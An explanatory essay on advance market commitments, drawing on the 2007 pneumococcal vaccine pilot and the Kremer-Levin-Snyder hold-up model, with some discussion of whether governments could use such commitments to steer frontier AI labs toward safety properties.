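# Advance market commitments as a way for governments to steer private frontier AI development

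## What an advance market commitment is

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet makes at scale, once the product meets stated conditions. The first AMC was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis. In February 2007 the Gates Foundation and five governments (those of Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway and Russia) pledged $1.5 billion to help the world's poorest countries buy these vaccines. According to Gavi's announcement, *Five nations and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation launch Advance Market* (2007), the donors would pay only if a vaccine met pre-set standards of efficacy and safety and developing countries asked for it.

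Gavi, the international alliance that finances vaccination in poor countries, ran the scheme. A manufacturer that joined had to commit to supplying a share of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it could earn the same share of the $1.5 billion fund. In Gavi's example, a firm that offered 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, could earn a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The fund paid an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses the firm sold, so the firm received $7 for each early dose, according to Gavi's guide to the process, and $3.50 or less for each later one. Before any of this, an independent committee had to confirm that the vaccine matched the target profile, the written list of conditions a product must meet before the buyer pays.

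An AMC, whether for vaccines or another product, legally binds its sponsors before firms invest. Any qualifying supplier can usually claim the subsidy. The fund pays only after sales, so it pays nothing if no qualifying product appears. In many designs, the final user must also choose the product and pay part of its price. Economists call this requirement a market test. It is meant to stop a firm from collecting the subsidy on a product that technically meets the target profile but is useless in practice.

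The 2007 pilot only partly fits the description of a commitment made before firms invest. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and versions that covered the strains common in poor countries were in late clinical trials. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) calls this a technologically close target, meaning one that needs mainly production capacity. A distant target, such as a malaria vaccine at the time, still needs research that may fail. (All three economists helped to design the pilot, so they are not neutral.) *Advanced Market Commitments* (Navarro, 2019), a literature review, reports the critic Donald Light's argument that the pilot was really an "advanced purchase commitment" and did nothing for research on new vaccines. Because the pilot's target was close, we can learn a good deal from it about getting factories built but rather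 little about getting discoveries made.

### Push and pull

Governments that want a new technology can pay for effort in advance through grants and research contracts, which is called push funding. They can also use pull funding, such as prizes and advance market commitments (AMCs), which pays only for results.

With push funding, the funder has to choose whom to back, usually knowing less than the researchers about whether an idea will work. The money can also run out before the work is finished. The Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Vaccines* (2005), the report of a working group at a Washington research institute, gave malaria as an example. The world was spending about $65 million a year on malaria vaccine research, while the lowest estimates put the cost of bringing a single new medicine to market at $300 million or more. Public and charitable money might therefore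 have paid for large trials of one candidate, with no backup if it failed. With pull funding, firms spend their own money on the approach they believe in, so the sponsor doesn't have to judge the science.

Somebody has to finance the years before the payout, and a small firm with a good idea may not be able to. The working group's answer was that large companies that expect to sell the final product will license or buy promising work from small ones long before the first sale. This is reasonable, since medicines for rich countries are developed this way, but it depends on there being large companies with cash and an interest. Pull funding also complements push funding, which supports research directly. Kremer, Levin and Snyder's paper presents pull funding as an addition to such support, and the third manufacturer to qualify under the pilot, the Serum Institute of India, had also received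 substantial push funding.

### Prizes, advance purchases, offtake and ordinary procurement

Several related instruments resemble an AMC but differ in who can earn the money, what they must do to earn it, when the sponsor pays, and who bears the loss if the product doesn't work.

| Instrument | Who can earn the money | For what | When the sponsor pays | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
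| Grant or research contract | A chosen team | Research effort | Before or during the work | The sponsor |
| Prize | Usually the first to reach the goal | One demonstrated result | Once, on success | The competitors |
| AMC | Usually any supplier that qualifies | Units of a product that meets the target profile | As units sell | The suppliers, including the risk that nobody wants the product |
| Advance purchase agreement | A named supplier | A stated quantity of an unfinished or unapproved product | On delivery, sometimes partly in advance | The supplier, and the buyer for anything it paid early |
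| Offtake agreement | A named supplier | Future output at an agreed price | On delivery | The supplier and its lenders |
| Ordinary procurement | The winner of a tender | A product that already exists, as a rule | On or after delivery | The supplier, for development it has already paid for |

The instrument most similar to an AMC is a prize, which is simpler because the sponsor pays once and needs no long contract. The working group insisted that it was proposing a market and not a prize, because a prize stops providing an incentive once somebody wins it. The winner has no obligation to manufacture the product cheaply, or at all, and a rival has no reason to bring out a better version later. Under the group's design, a superior second vaccine could take over the remaining subsidised sales. Navarro cites a counter-argument by Sonderholm that the design also had winner-takes-all features. That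 seems right at least where the first supplier can use up a fixed fund before a competitor enters the market. An AMC can also be combined with prizes. The terms that Gavi (2025) put to its board for a newer scheme include a payment on each dose as well as lump sums of $10 million to $25 million for manufacturing milestones, which are effectively prizes.

An advance purchase agreement is a contract with a named supplier to buy a stated quantity of a product before it is finished or approved. Britain used one to get a meningitis C vaccine. In 1994 health officials noticed cases rising, asked manufacturers what they had in development, and learned that a vaccine was in its early stages. They announced in 1996 that they would issue a tender, and in 1999 they issued it for 18 million doses. Three companies responded, and the government negotiated a guaranteed purchase with each, reserving the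 largest order for whichever reached the market first. Wyeth Lederle was first, with an order for about 10 million doses. The American government did something similar in 2020, when it guaranteed orders for COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would succeed. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts those orders as an AMC. The difference between an advance purchase agreement and an AMC is small. The Center for Global Development recommended contracts with named suppliers for products close to market. For products that still needed research, it recommended an open offer, in which firms compete for the right to the guaranteed price.

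In an offtake agreement, familiar from energy and mining, a buyer agrees to buy a supplier's future output at a set price and pays on delivery. The supplier uses the contract to get a bank loan to build the plant. Usually the technology is known, and the uncertainty is whether the supplier can build and run the plant at the expected cost.

In ordinary procurement, the government buys what suppliers can already offer, at a price settled at the time of purchase. A budget for such purchases is not a promise to spend it. In August 2026, for example, the British government opened the first four competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy and test British AI for public services. The sum covers the lifetime of the scheme and does not commit the government to spend it all on those four (Salvador, 2026, *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*). A company therefore cannot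 count the £100 million as future revenue.

Congress authorised nearly $6 billion of spending for Project BioShield, an American programme to buy countermeasures against bioterrorism, but unlike an advance market commitment, the programme did not commit to a price for any product. A firm that succeeded would still have had to negotiate the price with the only large customer. The authority also lapsed after five years, which was probably less time than the products would take to develop. Many of the drug and biotech companies that the working group interviewed thought the legislation had not gone far enough.

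### Where the idea came from

In their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*, the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed that funding agencies commit to buy vaccines for neglected diseases if anyone developed them, and leave the choice of research strategy to private firms. The Center for Global Development then gathered economists, lawyers, public health specialists and people from industry to find out whether anyone could write such a commitment as a contract. After two years of work, the group published draft terms with its report in April 2005.

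Barder (2005), in a short summary also titled *Making Markets for Vaccines*, set out the group's example for malaria. Sponsors would guarantee $15 per treatment for the first 200 million treatments, a market of about $3 billion. The country using the vaccine would pay $1 of the $15 and the sponsors the other $14. After the first 200 million treatments, the manufacturer would have to keep selling at $1. The figures were illustrative, but the pilot used almost the same structure, with a high price first in exchange for a low price later.

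Politicians took up the proposal quickly. By June 2005 the G7 finance ministers had agreed that AMCs were potentially a powerful mechanism, according to the Center for Global Development's *Advance Market Commitment*. The Rome pledge followed within two years, before much of the design work was done. Gavi dates the call for applications to the assessment committee to May 2007 and the first meeting of the economists advising on price to August. The scheme did not open to manufacturers until 2009. By then the target had changed from the distant ones that inspired the idea, such as malaria, to one that was much easier to achieve.

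### The gaps it is meant to fill

An AMC makes sense only if something would otherwise stop firms from developing the product. In the vaccine case, proponents pointed to three obstacles, which call for different responses from the sponsor.

The most visible reason companies neglect some products is that the users are too poor to pay. Of the more than 1,200 drugs licensed worldwide between 1975 and 1997, commercial companies developed only four specifically for tropical diseases of humans. *Advance Market Commitments* (Barder, Kremer and Williams, 2006) points out that this is technically not a market failure, because firms are responding accurately to how little people can spend. The remedy is for somebody richer to pay, and an advance market commitment is one way to do so.

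Vaccines also benefit people other than the buyer. A vaccinated child is less likely to infect the neighbours, who have contributed nothing. Similarly, research on an HIV vaccine would help dozens of countries, so no small country has a reason to fund it alone, and each can hope that another will. Sponsors can partly solve this problem by pooling their money, as the six did in Rome.

The subtlest obstacle is hold-up, the buyer's power to force the price down once the supplier has spent money it cannot recover. Governments want firms to spend heavily on research and factories before a vaccine exists, but once it exists they want the lowest possible price, so that a limited budget protects as many people as possible. A handful of agencies, such as UNICEF, buy most vaccines for poor countries, which gives them the bargaining power to get that price. Each position is sensible at the time, but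 firms can foresee the change and decline to invest. An AMC addresses this by fixing the price while the buyer still wants the firm to invest. Economists who model AMCs formally treat hold-up as the central problem.

### Frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse and increasingly act on a user's behalf. The May 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the five major labs in the United States. The labs are private businesses that earn large revenues from private customers.

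Governments can influence frontier AI developers through rules, grants, purchases or ownership. Purchases are already substantial. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, describe governments as major users, investors and market shapers as well as regulators, and report that American federal agencies had listed 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026. But governments also stop buying. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the administration set out a six-month phase-out of its products. A lab that saw this might well give less weight to a government's promise to buy its products several years from now.

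A government might offer a premium on every AI chip or model licence that passed a published test for some safety property, meaning a feature of an AI system or its hardware that lowers the risk of serious harm. The terms could closely follow those of the vaccine scheme, but the promise might have less influence on what companies build. The Center for Global Development put the entire market for vaccines in developing countries at about $500 million a year, so the $1.5 billion commitment equalled three years of those countries' vaccine purchases. A frontier lab has plenty of other customers who can pay.

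People have begun to look at the idea. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned a group that was considering an AMC for AI safety "credits", though this is limited evidence. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (2026) announces a year of consultation on tools to help governments in poorer countries buy better AI products and give firms reasons to make them. It focuses on products and services for those governments rather than on steering the companies that train the largest models.

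A government considering an advance market commitment would first have to check whether a lack of demand is the problem, since paying a lab for something it would have built anyway achieves nothing. If a buyer is lacking, the government must decide exactly what to buy and devise a test that labs cannot pass without delivering it. It can then decide how much to promise and how to divide the money among suppliers. The promise has to be credible to a company planning several years ahead, through elections and changes of policy. Navarro's review lists much the same problems for vaccines, along with the risk that political influence shapes the terms. Before signing anything, the government should compare the finished design with a grant, a rule or a stake in the company, any of which might get the same result for less money.

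## How a guaranteed purchase changes what a firm invests in

Because of hold-up, a firm may not develop a product at all, or may build too small a factory for it. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020; published in *Management Science* in 2022) mathematically model this problem and the ways an earlier promise can solve it. They present this as the first formal analysis of AMCs. The product in their model is a vaccine, but they note that it could be any new good or service.

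The model has a firm that can develop the vaccine, a poor country that would use it but cannot pay, and a donor that buys on the country's behalf. The donor cares about the country's health, but less than it cares about its own money. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The donor puts a fund of size F into escrow, an account set aside for this one purpose, and promises a subsidy of s on each unit sold until the fund is empty.
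2. The firm decides whether to spend R on research and how much production capacity to build, at a cost of K per unit of capacity. It cannot recover this money later.
3. The donor and the firm bargain over the price and quantity of all future sales. Each unit costs the firm a further c to make.

The firm's bargaining weight, β, is its share of the gains from trade in step 3. If the talks fail, nothing is sold and both sides get nothing. They bargain even when there is an AMC, so the firm can't assume it will keep the whole subsidy.

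### A worked example of hold-up

Suppose the research costs 60, and the finished product is worth 100 more to the donor than it costs to produce. If the firm develops it, the two sides together gain 40. But if the firm expects to get only half of the 100 when they negotiate the price, it would lose 10, so it doesn't invest. It can't use the 60 to argue for a higher price, because by then it has already spent the money, whether or not they reach a deal.

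Now suppose the donor first locks 20 in escrow. A deal then releases 120, made up of the 100 of surplus and the 20 that neither side can otherwise touch. The firm's half is 60, which just covers the research. In general the fund has to be

F = (R − π) / β,

where π is what the firm would earn from bargaining without the fund, before it subtracts the research. Here that gives (60 − 50) / ½ = 20.

The fund has to be twice the firm's shortfall because the donor recovers half of the money by bargaining for a lower price. If the contract let the firm keep the entire subsidy, a fund of 10 would be enough. The donor's net gain is 40 in both cases, since it either pays 20 and gets 10 back through the lower price or pays 10 and gets nothing back.

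The research in this example always succeeds, as it does in the model. If it succeeded only four times in five, the firm would need to expect to earn 75 from a success to justify spending 60, and the fund would have to rise from 20 to 50. The project would still be worthwhile, since the expected surplus would be 80. The right size for the fund therefore depends heavily on the odds of failure, which the firm may know much better than the donor.

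### Why the donor must not be able to take the money back

Suppose instead that the donor can spend the 20 on something else if the talks fail. Releasing the money then costs the donor 20 and brings the firm 20, so it adds nothing to the gains from a deal. The two sides again divide 100, so the firm expects 50 and doesn't invest. A larger fund wouldn't help either, because any extra money for the firm would cost the donor the same amount.

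The donor can weaken the promise less obviously by keeping the interest on the fund. In Kremer and colleagues' model, this removes the incentive completely. The right to collect interest on a sum forever is worth as much as the sum itself, so for every dollar of subsidy the donor releases, it gives up future interest worth a dollar.

The escrow is credible because the donor and the account's administrator cannot agree between themselves to use the money differently. The economists add that giving the firm a right to sue over any diversion would have the same effect. On this logic, a budget that officials can later move to another programme is worth nothing to the firm. That result is extreme because the donor in the model has no reputation to lose, whereas a real government that expects to make more such promises has some reason to keep this one.

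### Getting a large enough factory

Hold-up also affects how much capacity a firm builds, even when the research is finished. Let P(Q) be the most that the donor would pay for one more unit when it already receives Q units a year. This value falls as Q rises. Let κ be the yearly cost of a unit of capacity, which is K multiplied by the interest rate. If the donor owned the firm, it would expand the factory until

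P(Q) = c + κ.

An independent firm pays all of κ but gets only the share β of the surplus on the extra unit. It therefore stops expanding when β(P(Q) − c) = κ, or

P(Q) = c + κ/β.

A firm that keeps half of the surplus thus behaves as if capacity cost twice as much as it does. A firm with almost no bargaining power builds almost nothing, while a firm with nearly all of it builds nearly the right amount without any help.

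A frontier AI lab with many private customers presumably has a strong bargaining position when it sells a general-purpose model to a government, so it has little reason to fear hold-up. But if it develops a safety property that only the government will pay for, it faces a single buyer, much like the vaccine firm.

In an invented example, suppose the first vaccine doses are worth $11 each to the donor, and the value of the next dose falls by $1 for every extra million doses a year. A dose costs $1 to make, and the capacity to make it costs $4 a year. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and the donor and the firm bargain as equals. A firm owned by the donor would build capacity for 6 million doses a year, because the next dose would be worth $5 and cost $5, including capacity. An independent firm stops at 2 million. The next dose is worth $9, which leaves $8 to share after production, and the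 firm's half, $4, just covers the cost of capacity.

#### Why a plain subsidy fails

Putting money into escrow and paying a subsidy on every dose until it runs out may not fix this. With an $80 million fund that earns interest and only one supplier, the firm in the model still builds capacity for just 2 million doses. The World Bank and Gavi had planned the vaccine pilot with a similar subsidy before they brought in economists to settle the details.

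The subsidy makes the firm richer without giving it a reason to expand, because the firm can collect the whole fund with a small factory if it waits. A larger factory would empty the fund sooner, but money left in escrow earns the same interest as the firm's own bank account, so collecting it early has no advantage. The firm's profit is what it would earn without the AMC plus βF, which doesn't depend on the size of the factory.

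A subsidy that never ran out would avoid this, because selling more today would no longer reduce the subsidy available tomorrow. But donors' budget rules rarely allow permanent promises. The donor could instead let a third party, such as a bank, keep the interest on the fund. The money would then lose value the longer it stayed there, giving the firm a reason to sell faster. The donor could recover the cost by charging the bank in advance for the right to the interest. But this works best when the scheme lasts a very long time, which is also a difficult commitment for the donor.

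#### Supply commitments

Under a supply commitment like the pilot's, the firm cannot claim a larger share of the fund than its share of the target quantity, however long it waits, so a larger factory earns it more in total. In the example, with a target of 4 million doses a year, the same $80 million is enough to get the firm to build capacity for all 4 million.

This is also the capacity that the best permanent subsidy would produce, but the donor can finish paying within a few years. It can pay a high subsidy for a short time or a low one for longer, since only the total value matters to the firm. The target must be at least as high as the quantity the donor expects. With a lower target, the firm could claim the whole fund before reaching that quantity, and further expansion would earn it nothing extra. Kremer, Levin and Snyder were among the advisers who recommended a supply commitment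 for the pilot, so their model is partly a defence of their own advice.

A supply commitment still falls short of the efficient 6 million doses. To get the last 2 million, the donor would also have to raise the subsidy on all the others, and past a certain point it would rather save the money. When the firm has strong bargaining power, the donor may prefer to offer no per-unit subsidy. In the example, that happens once the firm keeps more than about 63 per cent of the surplus.

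#### Forcing contracts

Under a forcing contract, the firm receives the subsidy only if it supplies at least a specified quantity. The donor can set that quantity at the efficient level of 6 million doses and make the fund just large enough for the firm to accept. In the example, this again takes $80 million, though the two funds can differ in other cases.

The table shows the results for each design. Gains are in millions of dollars a year, after all costs, including the donor's payment into the fund.

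| Design | Capacity (million doses a year) | Firm's gain | Donor's gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No commitment | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| $80 million fund with a plain subsidy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| $80 million fund with a supply commitment | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| $80 million fund with a forcing contract | 6 | 1 | 17 |

The plain subsidy only moves $4 million a year from the donor to the firm. The forcing contract triples capacity and leaves the firm no better off than it would be without a commitment. Kremer and colleagues prove that no other contract the firm would sign is better for the donor.

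The donor could also pay for capacity directly, through a capacity-forcing contract. That is simpler, but the firm might take the money and sell the factory for another use, or it "could build a shabby one and abandon it". If the donor can't rule this out, it has to pay for output. The American government's 2020 contract with Pfizer resembled a forcing contract, since the government agreed to pay about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it.

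A price cap can help too. The firm keeps its factory small partly because scarcity makes each dose more valuable to the donor and so raises the price, and a cap removes that advantage. In the model, a lump sum paid in advance and a cap that just covers production and capacity costs can together produce the efficient quantity. The firm must also accept a duty to supply, because otherwise it could refuse to sell until the donor lifted the cap.

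The firm also gains less from scarcity when the party it bargains with places less value on each dose. Donors can therefore improve the firm's incentives by paying into the fund and leaving the negotiations to a separate agency, as they did with Gavi in the pilot. If the donors and the agency each accounted for half of the value in the example, a very long-lasting subsidy could raise capacity to about 4.8 million doses, compared with 4 million when a single donor both funds the subsidy and negotiates.

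### More than one supplier

Competition weakens hold-up somewhat, because a firm that restricts its own capacity has less effect on the total supply. To model this, the economists divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to a deal over every order in which the parties could join. With the numbers above and no AMC, two suppliers would build capacity for a total of 2.4 million doses. More suppliers would raise the total a little, but never above 3 million, half the efficient amount, because each firm still pays for its factory before it bargains. For some unusual patterns of demand, an extra supplier can reduce total capacity.

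In the paper's model, if hold-up leaves capacity short to begin with, a plain subsidy from an interest-bearing fund adds no capacity for any number of identical suppliers, while a supply commitment always adds some. This is despite the suggestion in the paper's introduction that intense competition might make the plain subsidy work, which seems natural if rivals would race to claim the money before it ran out. The model's result may depend on the Shapley rule, under which a firm gets credit for unlocking the fund only in the cases where it joins the deal before any rival, and the credit doesn't depend on how large its factory is. If firms in practice took money from the fund in proportion to their sales, each would have some reason to build more to get ahead of the others.

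When research remains to be done, reserving money for later suppliers reduces the reward for being first, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder's shorter *Advance Market Commitments* points out. The sponsor may then have to promise much more in total to get the first product. Kremer and Glennerster's original proposal concentrated the reward on one supplier and relied on a price cap to protect buyers afterwards. The pilot's sponsors wanted several suppliers, to hold down long-run prices and avoid interruptions. Spreading the money makes sense if the sponsor doubts it can enforce a price cap and penalties for missed deliveries over many years. If the main worry is that nobody will invent the product, I expect concentrating the money to work better.

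### Close and distant targets

For a close target, the sponsor is mainly paying for capacity, so the details of the subsidy matter a lot, as the table shows. If the target is distant, the firm must first decide whether to do the research at all, which depends on the total reward. A plain subsidy can therefore induce research even though it doesn't increase capacity. In the hold-up example, a fund of 20 is enough for the firm to invest, whether the money arrives quickly or slowly. But once the product exists, the firm still builds too small a factory, so a sponsor that wants large quantities also needs a supply commitment or a forcing contract.

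The firm's private information also changes as the product develops. Close to production, the firm usually knows its costs and the sponsor doesn't. The pilot's economic advisers interviewed people in the industry, consultants and their own experts, and still found it hard to narrow down the cost of a dose. Under a forcing contract, the firm will refuse if the sponsor's cost estimate is too low, and the sponsor will overpay if it is too high.

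The sponsor can offer a choice of contracts, with a larger quantity meant for a low-cost firm and a smaller one for a high-cost firm. But a low-cost firm may pretend that its costs are high. To discourage this, the sponsor has to leave the low-cost firm some extra profit, and it also asks the high-cost firm for fewer doses so that pretending is less profitable. A firm with enough bargaining power is an exception, because it would earn so much without the contract that lying would gain it nothing more. If costs turn out to be low, critics can call the extra profit a giveaway, as they did after the pneumococcal pilot. The sponsor could have avoided that profit only by accepting even fewer doses if costs had been high.

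Many years before production, the firm may know no more about its future costs than the sponsor does, so it has no private information to profit from. Kremer and colleagues show that a distant target can therefore be cheaper for the sponsor than a close one, even though the sponsor must also induce research. The sponsor needs to cover only the part of the research cost that exceeds the profit the firm already expects from bargaining.

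That comparison probably makes distant targets look better than they are, because research in the model never fails. Their shorter paper notes that researchers working on a distant product may know much more than the funder about its chance of success. With pull funding, the funder doesn't have to pick the most promising team, but it still has to judge the odds of success when it decides how much to promise.

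### The user's copayment as a kill switch

A sponsor with a close target can look at the products in development and describe fairly exactly what it wants. With a distant target, it has to write the target profile before anyone knows what the product will be like, so a firm might meet every written condition with a useless product.

Suppose that the firm in the hold-up example can skip the research and produce a useless vaccine of this kind at no cost. The donor accepts it, because refusing would leave the 20 locked in escrow, while accepting lets the two sides split the money and take 10 each. The firm would make a profit of 10 from the useless vaccine and zero from the real one, so it skips the research. A larger fund doesn't change its choice. With 100 in escrow, the firm would make 50 from the useless vaccine and 40 from the real one.

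The solution is to require the country that will use the vaccine to pay a small part of the price. The country has no reason to pay anything for a useless vaccine, so it won't buy one, and without a sale the firm gets no subsidy. The firm now earns nothing by cheating, and a fund of 20 is again just enough to pay for the research. The economists call this market test, described earlier, a "kill switch". They give the switch to the country because the donor can't be trusted to use it when there is locked money to share.

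Giving the donor more freedom to interpret the target profile would not solve the problem. The donor could then threaten to reject a good product on a strict reading of the profile unless the firm cut its price, and the hold-up would return.

The test works only if the user can recognise a useless product and cares about the benefit the sponsor is trying to buy. In the model, the country itself gets the health benefit, but an AI safety property may mainly protect people other than the customer. A customer might then refuse to pay for a safety feature that works, or pay for an otherwise useful model whose safety feature does nothing. The vaccine market has a milder version of this problem. Kremer and colleagues cite Sonderholm's objection that countries may prefer a vaccine that is culturally acceptable but less effective, which leaves donors to decide whether to respect that choice.

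The copayment in the basic version of the test is close to zero. A larger one could lead the country to turn down a good product. Requiring a copayment also gives the country some bargaining power, since it can block the subsidy by withholding its payment. When the economists let the donor, the firm and the country bargain together, the requirement shifts part of the subsidy's value from the firm to the country, which weakens the firm's reason to invest. The donor can offset this with a higher subsidy. For a close target, where the donor can check the product before committing any money, it may do better to leave the copayment out.

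## What vaccine purchase commitments achieved

The sponsors of the pneumococcal pilot signed the legal agreements in June 2009, more than two years after pledging the money. By then two companies were close to selling a suitable vaccine. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) won European approval for one in March 2009, and that month Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, applied for an American licence for another. GSK soon opened a $411 million plant in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year, according to Snyder, Begor and Berndt in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2011). (Snyder and Berndt had both advised on the pilot's design.) A plant of that size takes years to build, so GSK had presumably started it well before it could sign a contract, although the 2007 pledge may have encouraged the investment.

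UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf, asked for offers in September 2009. GSK, Pfizer and two Indian firms, the Serum Institute of India and Panacea Biotec, expressed interest. In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for up to ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose once the subsidy ran out. In return, each could receive up to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million, and would collect it in a little over two years if it sold its full quantity. The two firms also promised a combined total of about 51 million doses for 2010 to 2012, while they expanded production.

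UNICEF deliberately bought less than its forecast of demand and kept 70 per cent of the fund for later tenders. According to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, UNICEF hoped this would encourage other manufacturers to finish their vaccines and lead to lower prices.

### Who bore the risk of low demand

The contracts obliged the manufacturers to supply the full quantity if Gavi wanted it, but Gavi didn't have to order it. UNICEF guaranteed to buy only 20 per cent of the agreed annual quantity in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. For a firm that had promised 300 million doses over ten years, the guarantee covered 13.5 million, less than 5 per cent.

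People from the industry told Snyder and colleagues that uncertain demand was one of their main worries about joining. The economists therefore simulated a firm that expected an even chance of selling either 200 million doses a year or none. Under the pilot's terms, the firm offered no doses without the guarantee and the full 200 million with it. They chose round numbers to illustrate the trade-offs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. They argue more generally that whoever can influence a risk should bear it. Once a vaccine has succeeded in trials, the manufacturer can do little more to raise demand, while Gavi and the donors can help countries prepare for the vaccine.

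Gavi took on more of this risk in 2013 by guaranteeing payment of the basic price for 80 per cent of the doses that Pfizer was due to supply from 2013 to 2015. In exchange, Pfizer cut that price from $3.50 to $3.40, and then to $3.30 from 2014, including on the doses left under its earlier contracts.

A less visible risk was that Gavi might run out of money. The $1.5 billion covered only the subsidy, and Gavi had to pay most of the basic price from its general budget, with small contributions from the countries. Snyder and colleagues calculated that Gavi would have to spend $6.3 billion if manufacturers supplied the full 200 million doses a year for ten years. In 2019 Gavi sent UNICEF $448 million for pneumococcal vaccine, of which only $74 million came from the AMC fund, according to its annual report on the scheme, *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*. Manufacturers therefore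 relied on Gavi to keep raising money that no donor had yet set aside. Snyder and colleagues suggest that future sponsors set aside enough for the basic price as well.

### Later contracts and the end of the fund

UNICEF held five tenders in all. The table lists the contracts, with the price that applied after the subsidy ran out.

| Signed | Supplier | Doses a year (millions) | Price at signing | Share of the fund ($ millions) |
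|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 | $3.50 | 225 |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 | $3.50 | 225 |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 | $3.50 | 135 |
| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 | $3.50 | 135 |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 | $3.40 | 180 |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 | $3.40 | 195 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 | $2.95 | 142.5 |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute | 10 | $2.00 | 75 |

Prices fell slowly while there were only two suppliers. By 2019 GSK charged $3.05 a dose, and Pfizer charged $2.90 a dose for its four-dose vial. Gavi put the savings from these cuts at $546 million over the life of the contracts. The Serum Institute then entered at $2.00 a dose. It had expressed interest in 2009, but its vaccine did not pass the World Health Organization's quality review, which UNICEF requires, until December 2019.

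The Serum Institute's contract left $187.5 million of the fund unallocated, an eighth of the original pledge. Two days after the company signed, the donors withdrew this money and moved it to a new fund for COVID-19, according to *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020). UNICEF had kept money back for ten years partly to attract new manufacturers. The Serum Institute, the first of them, got 5 per cent of the fund, and the others, which Gavi expected to have approved vaccines from 2021 or 2022, got nothing. Although the pandemic was a good reason to move the money, a company deciding whether to invest in the hope of a future tender would have reason to put less weight on a reserve that sponsors can withdraw.

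### How many children received the vaccine

Gavi's purchases of the new pneumococcal vaccines rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 164 million in 2016, then stayed at about 150 to 160 million a year. They never reached the 200 million that Gavi had planned for 2015. By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced a pneumococcal vaccine. In 2018, about 48 per cent of target children across the 73 countries received all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The largest gap was India, which did not start until 2017, and then in only five states.

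Gavi estimated that 225 million children had received the vaccine through the programme by the end of 2019, and that it would prevent more than 700,000 deaths by 2020. To judge what the AMC added, we also need to know how many of those children would have received the vaccine anyway.

### Comparisons with other vaccines

The older pneumococcal vaccine, which protected against seven strains, was first used in a country that Gavi supports nine years after its introduction in rich countries. For the newer vaccines that the AMC subsidised, Snyder and colleagues found almost no delay. They did not credit the AMC alone, because other programmes with the same aim began at about the same time. They also could not tell whether the sponsors would have done as well by spending the same money through ordinary purchasing.

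Kremer, Levin and Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccines with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in young children. Gavi bought both over a similar period but had no AMC for rotavirus. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi-supported countries by coverage worldwide, and tracked how quickly the ratio rose towards 1. Pneumococcal coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. They also note that shortages of rotavirus vaccine were more severe, which suggests that its manufacturers expanded more slowly.

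To turn the difference into a number of children, they used

extra infants = Σ (Pₜ − Rₜ) × Gₜ × Nₜ.

Pₜ and Rₜ are the ratios for the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines t years after introduction. Gₜ is global pneumococcal coverage and Nₜ is the number of infants in Gavi-supported countries. In a hypothetical year with ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, global coverage of 40 per cent and 80 million infants, the faster rollout would have reached (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.4 × 80 million, or 12.8 million, extra infants. The real figures for years two to ten add up to 67 million extra infants. At three doses each and an estimated 0.063 healthy years saved per dose, that is more than 12 million years of healthy life.

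The comparison assumes that without the AMC, the pneumococcal vaccine would have spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine. But Snyder and colleagues had pointed out in 2011 that rotavirus vaccination may have started slowly for other reasons, including a change in funding priorities and early doubts about the vaccine's safety in developing countries. The calculation attributes to the AMC any difference in speed that resulted from those causes.

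The comparison with the rotavirus vaccine also depends on the starting date. Kremer, Levin and Snyder start the pneumococcal series in 2008, although the older vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since about 2000. Starting in 2000 would probably make the pneumococcal vaccine look slower than the rotavirus vaccine. The later date is defensible, because the older vaccine missed strains that cause many infections in poor countries. But by then governments and doctors had years of experience with a pneumococcal vaccine, which may have made the new ones easier to introduce.

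The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked three people to assess the paper. All were broadly positive. Joel Tan, who was assigned to check the result's robustness, considered three diseases as comparisons and found lower coverage for the alternative vaccines than for rotavirus, so the economists don't seem to have picked an unusually slow vaccine as their comparison. But he suspected that they had overstated the health gain, because they relied on an old estimate of the damage from pneumococcal disease, which had been declining in poor countries for two decades before the AMC. The economists replied that they might also have understated the benefit, because they didn't count any effect the AMC had in speeding up the vaccines' development. Another reviewer, Dan Tortorice, recommended more work with different comparisons.

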